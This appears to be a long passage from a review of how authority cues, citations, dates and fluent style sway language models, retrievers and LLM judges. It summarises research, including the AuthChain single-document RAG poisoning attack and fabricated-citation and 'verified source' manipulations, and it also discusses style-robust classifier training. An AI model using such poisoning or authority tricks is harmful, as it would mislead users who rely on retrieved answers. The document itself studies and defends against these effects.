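Pradhan and Goley tried three additional instructions in the chat task. The first, a general request to evaluate all sources critically, had no meaningful effect. The second told the model to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third gave it the exact tests that would expose the planted errors, a checklist no real system could have in advance. The table shows the checklist's effect on the SPI.

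| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective doubt, because every model whose trust in the impossible statistics clearly fell also trusted the valid ones less. They are right by that strict standard, but the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. The checklist therefore helped the models distinguish them, though it also made Opus and Sonnet distrust much good evidence. In Qwen and OLMo, it raised trust in the impossible statistics as well.

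### Fabricated citations

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built FalseCite, a dataset of 82,000 false claims, for *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*. Each claim appears both alone and with an invented citation, which is either picked at random or suited to the topic. In one item, experts at a pop-culture website say that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. The team measured the share of final answers that contained false statements.

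| Model | No citation | Random citation | Citation that suits the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Every model made more errors when citations were added, GPT-4o-mini by far the most. Random citations caused more errors than suitable ones, which is odd, since suitable citations should have more effect on a model influenced by expertise. The error counts are also uncertain because GPT-4.1 labelled the answers without web access, and it was right only 75.2% of the time on a standard test of such labelling. In one published example, a plausible newspaper citation misled GPT-4.1 itself.

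FalseCite contains only false claims, so it can't show whether a citation makes models more willing to accept a claim or just more likely to make mistakes. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark with both true and false claims. Each of its 110,282 claims, drawn from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, appears with a real citation in one prompt and a fabricated one in another, for a total of 220,564 prompts. Each claim also appears without a citation as a baseline.

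Three small models answered the whole set, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, then judged whether each final answer contained an error. Because it had the correct label for every claim, it was a better judge than GPT-4.1 was for FalseCite. The table shows how fabricated citations changed the error rate.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
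|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | Almost no change |

The team attributes the errors on true claims to "authority pressure". But each citation supports its claim, so a model that deferred to it would accept true claims more readily. The results for Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku look more like suspicion, because a fabricated citation made them reject more true claims and accept fewer false ones. Errors on false claims fell by 6.5 points for Claude and by up to 13.9 for Llama. The judge's yes-or-no label also doesn't separate wrong verdicts from other errors, such as a correct verdict followed by invented details about the cited paper, so some of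 the errors on true claims may not be rejections.

The results on false claims matter most to an attacker, and fabricated citations raised errors on these claims by at most 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4. In three other models, they reduced errors. Mao and colleagues measured a much larger rise of almost 40 points for GPT-4o-mini. The two studies used different models, wordings and judges, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap.

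Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so citations didn't have to be fabricated to have this effect. However, Khurana and colleagues had no real citations for general-knowledge claims and borrowed them from the other three subjects, so many of those citations had nothing to do with the claim. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of true claims with a fabricated citation but on 42% of false claims with no citation, which contradicts the team's statement that the first condition was the worst for every model.

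The prestige of the cited journal had almost no effect. The researchers sorted 480 publications into four tiers, and each model's error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, in no consistent order. The form of the citation mattered more. Putting the source first, as in "According to" followed by a name, was one of the two most harmful forms in five models. Giving only an author and a year was the least harmful form in six models.

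A trained scorer could respond to citations more crudely, by rewarding their number. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model to predict which of two answers a rater would favour from surface features of their citations alone, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred answers from instruction-trained models to those from their base versions 86% of the time, and a comparison at equal citation counts showed that it was rewarding quantity. Naboulsi designed the scorer to be naive, so the result doesn't show how common such scorers are.

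### Institutions and recent dates

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that adds a single false document to a RAG system's collection. One part of the document supports the false answer by naming a respected institution and a recent date, and another part closely matches the question. The researchers tested the parts separately and together on six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, using 100 questions from each of three sets. The table shows the share of final answers that contained the false answer, averaged over the models, and, in brackets, the share of false documents that the system retrieved.

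| Question set | Authority part only | Question-matching part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.3% (99%) | 72.5% (99%) | 87.0% (98%) |
| MS-MARCO | 58.0% (68%) | 56.7% (89%) | 81.5% (91%) |
| Natural Questions | 55.2% (65%) | 61.8% (93%) | 77.8% (94%) |

On the last two sets, the system often failed to retrieve the document with only the authority part, which lowered its success rate. Assuming the attack could succeed only if the system retrieved the document, the authority part worked in about 85% of the cases where the system did so, compared with about 65% for the question-matching part.

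A second experiment tested the authority part on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. The researchers changed the answer in genuine documents to a false one, then made a second version of each with the institutional support and the date. When half of the documents supplied were correct, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the false answer an average of 32.2% of the time with the plain versions and 60.9% with the authoritative ones. When three quarters were correct, the averages were 9% and 45%. At least for these older models, authority could override both their own knowledge and a majority of correct documents.

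The experiment does not test the institution and the date separately, so either could be responsible. Results for the full AuthChain document are also harder to interpret, because it is longer than either part alone and both parts support the false answer.

Repetition can matter a great deal, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?*. They showed 13 open models two tables that gave different values for the same fact about a fictional person, building or event. No model could know the answer, and the plain tables removed differences in writing style. The team first recorded the probability of each answer without any source, then added source names and measured the change:

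$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

If the probability a model gives answer A rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency over the user is 0.10. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 models also preferred information with a named source to information without one.

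The models preferred the government's table to a social media user's, but showing the user's table twice made every model prefer it. When the researchers instead named two users above a single table, the models still preferred the government's. Repeating the text therefore had more effect than adding a second supporter. Repetition could also explain part of AuthChain's success when both parts of the document appear together.

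Schuster, Gautam and Markert also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no conflicting facts to resolve. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference matched the direction of their behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it was significantly reversed. A model's credibility ratings only imperfectly predict which source it will follow in an answer.

### Rank and the word "verified"

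A more senior source might make a false claim more convincing. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, followed by a line saying which answer a particular person thought was correct, and measured the models' final answers. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly with no hint. A wrong hint from a first-year medical student lowered this by 1.9 percentage points, and the same hint from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers.

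Most of the other models followed the same general pattern, but their baselines are less trustworthy. Qwen-2.5-14B answered only 29.5% of the algebra questions correctly with no hint, and wrong hints raised its accuracy by 11 to 19 points. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the model write anything, so the baseline probably understates the model's ability. Even so, the more senior the person giving the wrong hint, the lower the model's accuracy was.

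The wording of an endorsement also matters. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a different answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note changed 45% to 88% of the correct final answers to the wrong one. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no more errors than before. In the five open models, hedged notes did the least damage and "verified" ones the most, although every note named the same wrong answer.

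Kumar and Chopra then compared these notes with a user who claims to be an expert. For each kind of claim they found a direction *v* (of length 1) in the model's internal activations that went with it, and removed that direction from the activation *h*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the direction for sources cut wrong answers by 69.6 points after a source's note, but by only 16.8 points after a user's claim. Removing the direction for users cut wrong answers by 10.8 points after a source's note and by 41.6 points after a user's claim. A developer who trains a model not to defer to its users therefore can't assume that it will also resist an authoritative passage.

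These strong effects of rank seem to conflict with the flat results for journal prestige in AuthorityBench and the weak effect of academic titles in the experiments by Schuster, Gautam and Markert. One possible explanation is that models may respond less to status in general than to whether a source seems right for the claim. A board-certified physician's rank bears directly on a medical question, whereas being a professor has little to do with knowing a building's height or a stranger's date of birth. The physician's rank is also stated in the text, while a model has to know a journal's standing already.

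### The fit between speaker and vocabulary

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested this kind of fit by asking six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the credibility of deep-sounding but meaningless New-Age statements from 1 to 7. The statements were attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the same statements in an earlier study, and a sample of 301 of those people rated the physicist 0.64 points higher than the spiritual leader.

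The models mostly did the opposite. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of a survey participant, which gave 12 comparisons. The spiritual leader scored higher than the physicist in ten of them, and the two were nearly level in the others. Guan then replaced the New-Age terms with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", leaving the statements just as empty. The physicist now scored higher in ten of the 12. When GPT-5 answered as itself, for example, the physicist went from 0.92 points behind to 0.36 ahead.

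The ratings changed mainly because the speaker who no longer fitted the style was rated lower. The spiritual leader's rating fell in every comparison, by 0.4 to 4.6 points, while the physicist's rose by 0.89 at most. Each style had only two statements, so the size of the effect on other texts is uncertain. But the statements had no content to assess, so the speaker and the words must have caused the shift.

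Pradhan and Goley similarly found that technical jargon did little to help the analyst when the method didn't suit the question. A scholarly style may therefore raise a false passage's score most when readers expect that style for the subject. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, and nobody has tested it on passages in a RAG system.

### Expert labels and language-model judges

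Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' output. Like a prompted scorer, the judge reads a text and gives a verdict on it. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines authority bias in these judges as giving undue credit to answers that refer to research, standards or experts, even when the references are irrelevant or fabricated.

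In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o which answer it preferred in each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, and added a line about who had written each one. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62 pairs when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source, and in 44 pairs when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and in 42 pairs when the dates were reversed. With the same date labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first answer in 58 and 42 pairs respectively.

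The two judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities of the text, such as clarity or completeness. A developer who checked a prompted scorer's explanations for signs that it relied on authority could therefore miss the problem.

A confident tone can influence judges too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose the better of two summaries, which in most pairs had the same content. Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone moved 4 to 11% of all verdicts in its favour. The shift grew to 8 to 14% when the prompt asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.

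A third procedure reduced the shift to between 0 and 2%. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the texts as evidence, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. Part of this improvement comes from ties. When the two summaries said the same thing and carried no labels, judges using this procedure declared a tie in 82 to 94% of cases, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A credibility scorer that rates a single passage cannot declare a tie. It could also quote only from that passage, so the quotations would show only what a false passage says.

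## Falsehoods that look credible without an attacker

In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells contain 48 chromosomes. Textbooks repeated the number for more than thirty years, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956. A passage from one of the older textbooks makes its false central claim in an even tone, with a precise figure and perhaps a reference to Painter's real study. Textbook passages have these features whether or not their claims are right.

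Language models write their mistakes in an authoritative style, which is why Schuster, Shah and colleagues had trouble detecting Grover's false answers. The risk from these unintended falsehoods depends on how many false passages have a credible style and how many true ones do.

### Errors in clinical notes

A hospital's discharge note, which summarises a patient's stay and gives instructions for afterwards, can contain a wrong instruction in perfect clinical prose. In 2026 a team led by Mahmud Omar published a test in *The Lancet Digital Health* of whether language models detect such errors. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a number of real discharge notes. The team also used 140 examples of misinformation from health discussions on social media, along with simulated clinical cases that physicians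 had checked. It asked 20 models whether each text contained anything medically wrong, and counted a false claim as accepted when the model didn't flag it.

In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations inserted in the discharge notes but about 8.9% of the claims from social media. One of the recommendations told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. In *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, where much of the team works, senior author Eyal Klang concludes that a claim's wording influences these models more than its correctness does.

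The comparison can't establish that, because the two sets of texts contained different claims. (Science-Based Medicine reports that the team phrased the same claims in both styles, which conflicts with the other accounts of the design.) The claims from social media were common rumours, including one about the medical use of garlic, and the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them. The physicians' recommendations were newly invented, and some, such as dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it, sound harmless. Each also appeared in a long document that was otherwise genuine.

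The simulated cases also suggest that format is not the whole explanation. Physicians had validated the cases as realistic, yet the models accepted few of the false claims in them. Telling the models that a senior clinician endorsed a statement also had little effect, raising average acceptance from 32% to 35%.

The 46.1% still shows how often these models missed a single error in a real clinical document, which is how an honest mistake would reach a prompted scorer. Larger models missed fewer errors. Across all the texts, models with under 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with over 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a low rate can be misleading. One medical model accepted none of the false claims only because it refused to answer almost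 every question.

### A hoax that became an honest mistake

Bixonimania, the invented skin condition, began as a deliberate test but later spread without anyone's help. Besides the two fake preprints, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, a chatbot would suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions first, and bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned time in front of a screen.

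One of the preprints states that the entire paper is made up, and describes its participants as 50 made-up individuals. Anyone who read that far would stop trusting it. But a retrieval system cuts documents into passages, and a passage about the symptoms may not include either statement. A text-only estimator would then have only a clinical description in the usual format to score.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute later cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their article described bixonimania as an emerging pigmentation condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she could not test this separately. The three researchers apparently mistook the hoax for genuine research, so their sentence about it was an honest mistake,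 but it came from a real institution, included a working reference and had passed peer review. An estimator that considered the publisher as well as the text might have scored it even higher.

*Cureus* retracted the article after the hoax came to light. A retraction doesn't change the text of copies already in an index, so a text-only estimator would give them the same score as before.

### Retrievers and machine-written text

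A false passage can do harm only if the retriever finds it, and some retrievers are biased toward machine-written text. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural retrievers, which match questions to passages by comparing vectors, rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original even when both mean the same thing.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, trace this preference to low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between average perplexity and average relevance score was below −0.8 on all three document collections. Wang and colleagues argue that retrievers had already learned from human text to use perplexity, and that the effect became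 visible only when language models began to produce a lot of very predictable prose.

To estimate the effect itself, they used a statistical method called two-stage least squares. It predicts each document's perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote it, then predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the result reduces to a ratio of two gaps:

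$$\hat\beta = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{machine}} - \bar{R}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\text{machine}} - \bar{P}_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average relevance score and $\bar{P}$ the average perplexity. A negative value means the more predictable machine text scored higher. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. But the ratio isolates the effect of perplexity only if machine rewriting affects the score through perplexity alone. If the rewrite is also shorter or uses more specific words, the estimate includes the effect of those changes too.

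Two later studies give more weight to how the retriever was trained. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared versions of Contriever, a retriever whose first training stage uses no relevance labels, after different further training. They mixed human-written passages with Llama 2 rewrites and recorded which version of the correct passage came first. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each version came first. SciFact contains scientific claims, NQ320K contains search questions, and MS MARCO is the large set of questions and labelled passages that developers most often use to train retrievers.

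| Contriever's further training | SciFact, human first | SciFact, machine first | NQ320K, human first | NQ320K, machine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Human text from the same dataset | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| Machine text from the same dataset | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Contriever preferred human text at first and machine text after training on MS MARCO. Training on human passages from NQ320K made it prefer human text, so this retriever does not always favor machine text. The last row suggests a possible feedback loop, in which retrievers trained on a web full of machine-written text learn to prefer it.

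Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on pairs of passages with the same meaning. If the explanation were right, the more predictable passage should usually have the higher relevance score. The more predictable passage scored higher in about half of the pairs or fewer, and in only 42.2% for the original Contriever on SciFact. This test also has a weakness, because they measured perplexity by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to the retriever's encoder, and further training may have left the two poorly matched.

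Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, suggest why relevance labels would have this effect. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable (lower in perplexity) and use slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to favour these features will also favour machine text. Perplexity alone explains little, since its correlation with relevance scores was between −0.033 and −0.021 over about 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents. The retrievers may be responding to a broader style that perplexity only partly reflects.

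Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels all favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though usually not by much. Machine-written versions took a median of about 54% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more, and the highest share was 67%. General-purpose embedding models, which many RAG systems use, varied more. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

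None of these experiments used false passages, so they measure only the advantage in retrieval that a machine-written falsehood would get from its style. A RAG system may then score the same passage with a credibility estimator that also gives fluent prose higher scores. The two effects would add up, but only in systems whose retriever ranks machine-written text higher.

### Pages edited for visibility

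Website owners also have a reason to add style cues. When a search engine writes an answer and cites a few sources, pages it doesn't cite lose visitors. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing pages so that these answers cite them more prominently. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) summarizes the usual advice as adding statistics, adopting an authoritative tone and improving fluency. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) also lists adding citations from credible sources and technical terms among the standard edits. These edits add nearly the same cues that might raise a credibility score.

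*GEO* (2023), which introduced the practice, tested several edits on the search engine Perplexity.ai. One of its two measures counts the words in the answer that draw on the page, giving more weight to those near the beginning. The other is a language model's rating of how much the page contributes to the answer.

| Edit | Weighted word count | Rated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 24.7 |
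| More keywords from the question | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Added quotations | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| Added statistics | 26.2 | 33.9 |

Quotations raised the word count by about a fifth, and statistics raised the rating by 37%. Later tests have often found no such gains. In *Think Before Writing* (2026), an unedited page had a visibility of 13.34% with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, and the standard edits lowered it to between 10.92% and 12.21%. With Gemini, visibility fell from 8.89% to between 4.62% and 5.62%, and Qwen-plus showed a similar drop. The study also proposes a rival method that nearly doubled visibility on Gemini, so the method's developers had some interest in the standard edits doing poorly.

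A difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. Most GEO experiments give the engine a fixed set of pages and measure only how it uses them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined public search engines and found that most of the variation in citations arises earlier, in retrieval. It also cites a benchmark in which most GEO methods were useless or harmful while ordinary search engine optimization still worked. Researchers also measure different things under the same name. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, counts at least nine quantities called visibility.

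Whether the edits work matters less for credibility scores than whether page owners make them. An owner who believes the advice will add statistics and references to every page on a site, including pages with errors. The survey notes that the added statistics are not guaranteed to be factual. The owner wants visitors and may never have heard of credibility estimators, but the edits will still make a falsehood look more scholarly to an estimator. The advice may lose its appeal if enough studies find no benefit, but it is unknown how many pages already follow it.

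### How common polished prose has become

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) estimate how much scholarly writing in astronomy now passes through a language model. They analysed 207,111 papers submitted between 2015 and mid-2026, counting 38 words that language models favour, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". For reference, they measured how often these words appear in papers from before 2020, written without a model's help, and in 392 papers whose authors disclose using one.

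A simplified version of the calculation shows how word counts become a share of papers. Suppose that assisted papers use the marker words *e* times as often as unassisted ones, and that the average over all papers is *m* times the unassisted rate. The assisted share is then

$$\pi = \frac{m - 1}{e - 1}$$

With *m* = 2.4 and *e* = 3.5, the share is 56%. With *e* = 5 it is 35%, so the result depends heavily on the comparison papers. It also depends on how often astronomers would use these words today if language models didn't exist, which nobody can observe.

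Saad and Ting's full model, which also allows for paper length, subfield and changes over time, gives an estimate of 54% for 2025, with a statistical uncertainty of plus or minus 8 percentage points. Other assumptions about today's unassisted rate could raise the estimate by up to 26 points, and it stayed at or above 36% in all their checks. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclose any assistance.

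Help from a language model doesn't make a paper wrong. Almost all the authors who disclosed it said they had used the model for grammar, clarity or other language editing. But a non-native speaker can now write as smoothly as anyone, whether or not their results are sound. Fluent academic English was probably some evidence of an author's training when it took years of practice or a paid editor, but it is much weaker evidence now. Astronomy papers may be unusual, but the tools that polish them will work equally well on a health blog.

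### What a style is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the value of a style as evidence. Let *p* be the share of credible passages in a collection, *a* the share of credible passages that have the style, and *b* the share of false passages that have it. The probability that a passage with the style is credible is

$$P(\text{credible} \mid \text{style}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose that half of the passages are credible and that 60% of the credible ones have a scholarly style. If only 10% of the false passages have it, the formula gives a passage in that style a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, chance of being credible. The table shows how this chance changes as more false passages have the style.

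| False passages with the style | Credible, if the passage has the style | Credible, if it lacks the style |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 80% | 43% | 67% |

The style's value as evidence depends on the ratio *a*/*b*. When 50% of false passages have the style, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and the style is almost no evidence of credibility. At 80%, the ratio is 0.75, and the style is evidence that a passage is false, because it is now more common in false passages than in credible ones.

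An estimator trained when the ratio was 6 would keep giving styled passages a score of 0.86 after the share of them that were true had dropped to 43%. If it accepted every passage with the style and rejected the rest, its accuracy would fall from 75% to 40% without any change to the estimator or any attack on it.

The even split between credible and false passages assumes a high share of false ones. If 90% of the passages in a collection are credible, a passage in the authoritative style has a 98%, 92% or 87% probability of being credible in the three cases. The last figure is below the 90% for a passage chosen at random, so the style is still evidence against credibility in that case, but a reader who trusted it would seldom be wrong. The style's loss of value as a signal matters most where false passages are common, as they may be in searches on disputed health questions.

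The calculation also holds *a* at 60%, although language models polish true passages as well. If 95% of credible passages and 80% of false ones had the style, a styled passage would have a 54% probability of being credible. The probability for an unstyled passage would fall to 20%, because few credible passages would still be plain. An estimator could then treat a lack of polish as evidence of falsehood, which would penalize careful authors who write without a language model.

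Combining several cues doesn't necessarily help. If references, statistics and neutral tone each had a ratio of 6 and occurred independently, all three together would have a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which implies a credibility of 99.5%. But a single rewrite can add all three. If they always appear together, their combined ratio is still 6, which implies a credibility of 86%. An estimator that treats them as independent will therefore greatly overestimate credibility.

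All these percentages are invented. To apply the formula to a real collection, a developer would have to check a sample of its passages for truth, then count how many of the true ones and how many of the false ones have the authoritative style. The sample would need to be recent and cover the same subject, because *a* and *b* can change over time and differ between subjects.

### When a cue earns a reward

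So far the style has spread for reasons unrelated to the score. The theory of strategic classification covers the case in which people respond to the classifier itself. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters describe a game in two moves. A designer publishes a classifier *f*, and each person it will judge then decides whether to change their features. In a slightly simplified form, someone with features *x* changes them to

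$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[v\,f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr]$$

where *f*(*y*) is 1 if the classifier accepts features *y* and 0 if it doesn't, *v* is the value of being accepted, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. The true label stays the same throughout. A designer who foresees these changes can choose a classifier that remains accurate after people have made them.

Suppose a true passage scores 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a false one scores 4. Acceptance is worth $10 to each passage's owner, and each extra point costs $4 in editing. If the threshold is 6, the owner of the false passage will spend $8 to gain two points and get it accepted. A designer who expects this can raise the threshold to 7. The false passage would then need three points, which cost $12, more than acceptance is worth, so its owner won't edit it. The true passage still qualifies without editing.

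This defence fails if a point costs only $1, because the owner of the false passage can then reach the top of the scale for $6 and pass any threshold. Wei and colleagues point out that language models can produce fluent and seemingly authoritative misinformation within seconds, which means most style cues cost almost nothing to add. A rewarded cue that costs nothing to add will end up on true and false passages alike, and its ratio *a*/*b* will approach 1.

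A reward can also encourage improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), Miller, Milli and Hardt distinguish gaming, which changes a feature but not the outcome, from improvement, which changes both. A student who memorises leaked answers is gaming a test, while one who studies the subject improves. The difference depends on whether the feature causes the outcome, so designing a classifier that rewards only improvement requires some knowledge of causes. Miller and colleagues prove that finding such a classifier is at least as hard as a non-trivial problem of causal inference.

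Adding a reference may or may not make a passage more accurate. If an author looks up a source to cite, finds that the claim is wrong and corrects it, the demand for references has improved the passage. But if a language model adds a plausible reference to a finished text, the claim stays the same. An estimator that uses only the text gives both passages the same credit for having a reference. It would encourage improvement only if false references were harder to supply than true ones.

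The prediction that a cue will lose its value depends on conditions that may not hold. Page owners must know or guess what raises the estimator's score, and they must gain something from a high score. Most web authors don't know that a RAG system will score their text. The cue must also be as easy to add to false passages as to true ones. An author who did the research already has the references, whereas someone inventing a claim has to fabricate them. This difference preserved some of a reference's value as a cue until language models removed most of the work of fabrication. Finally, the designer must leave the estimator unchanged. Retraining on recent passages would lower the weight of a cue that no longer separated true passages from false ones, provided that the new labels came from checking the claims.

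The marker words in astronomy papers show how quickly writers can respond. "Delve" became famous as a sign of machine writing in early 2024, and its use then fell, while other words typical of language models kept spreading. Saad and Ting find that the excess of marker words in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026. Authors here removed a cue that counted against them rather than adding one that counted in their favour, but the incentive is the same, and deleting a word is easy. Newer language models may also use the famous words less, which would produce the same decline without any decision by authors.

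## Training classifiers to ignore style

A designer who expects false passages to be written in a credible style can try to train a classifier to ignore style. Style-robust training usually attempts this by showing the classifier the same text in several styles. Researchers developed the main methods for classifiers of news, rumours and social media posts, and all the results below come from such classifiers, not from the credibility estimator of a RAG system.

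### The aim

Let *s*(*x*) be the score of passage *x*, and let *R* be a set of restylings that keep the passage's claims. The first requirement is that restyling should hardly move the score:

$$|s(r(x)) - s(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

A classifier that gave every passage 0.5 would meet this requirement perfectly and be useless. So true passages must also score higher than false ones, which means an AUC close to 1. Training combines the two requirements in one quantity to minimise:

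$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(s(x), y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(s(r(x)), s(x))\bigr]$$

The first term penalises scores that differ from the label *y*. The second penalises differences between the scores of two versions of a passage, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

In the toy model, references, statistics and neutral tone had weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. If training cuts these to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the scholarly Nobel passage scores 0.25 instead of 0.82, close to the plain version's 0.18. But a correct passage on Röntgen in the same two styles still gets the same two scores. The last column below adds a content input with a weight of 3. This input is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false.

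| Passage | Original weights | Reduced style weights | Reduced weights plus content |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, plain | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| False, scholarly | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True, plain | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| True, scholarly | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Training a classifier on versions of the same passage in different styles can reduce the weight it gives to style, but can't provide information about whether the passage is true. The classifier has to get that information from facts its encoder already stores or from patterns in the training labels.

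### Varied rewrites

Wu and colleagues built SheepDog, a classifier that uses RoBERTa, to resist the restyling they had devised. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in an objective or neutral style and another in a sensational or emotional style. SheepDog processes all three texts, and training minimises the sum of three losses.

The first is the ordinary classification loss on the original article. The second compares the predictions for the two rewrites, $\tilde{y}_R$ (sober) and $\tilde{y}_F$ (lurid), with the prediction $\tilde{y}$ for the original:

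$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\text{KL}(\tilde{y}_R, \tilde{y}) + \text{KL}(\tilde{y}_F, \tilde{y})\bigr]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If SheepDog gives the original an 80% chance of being fake and the sober version 30%, the divergence is more than 0.5. If it gives the sober version 75%, the divergence is below 0.01.

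The third loss trains SheepDog to predict why an article is false. GPT-3.5 reads each false training article and picks the reasons that apply, such as "lack of credible sources" or "false or misleading information", from a fixed list. These reasons are the training targets for all three versions of the article. True articles get no reasons.

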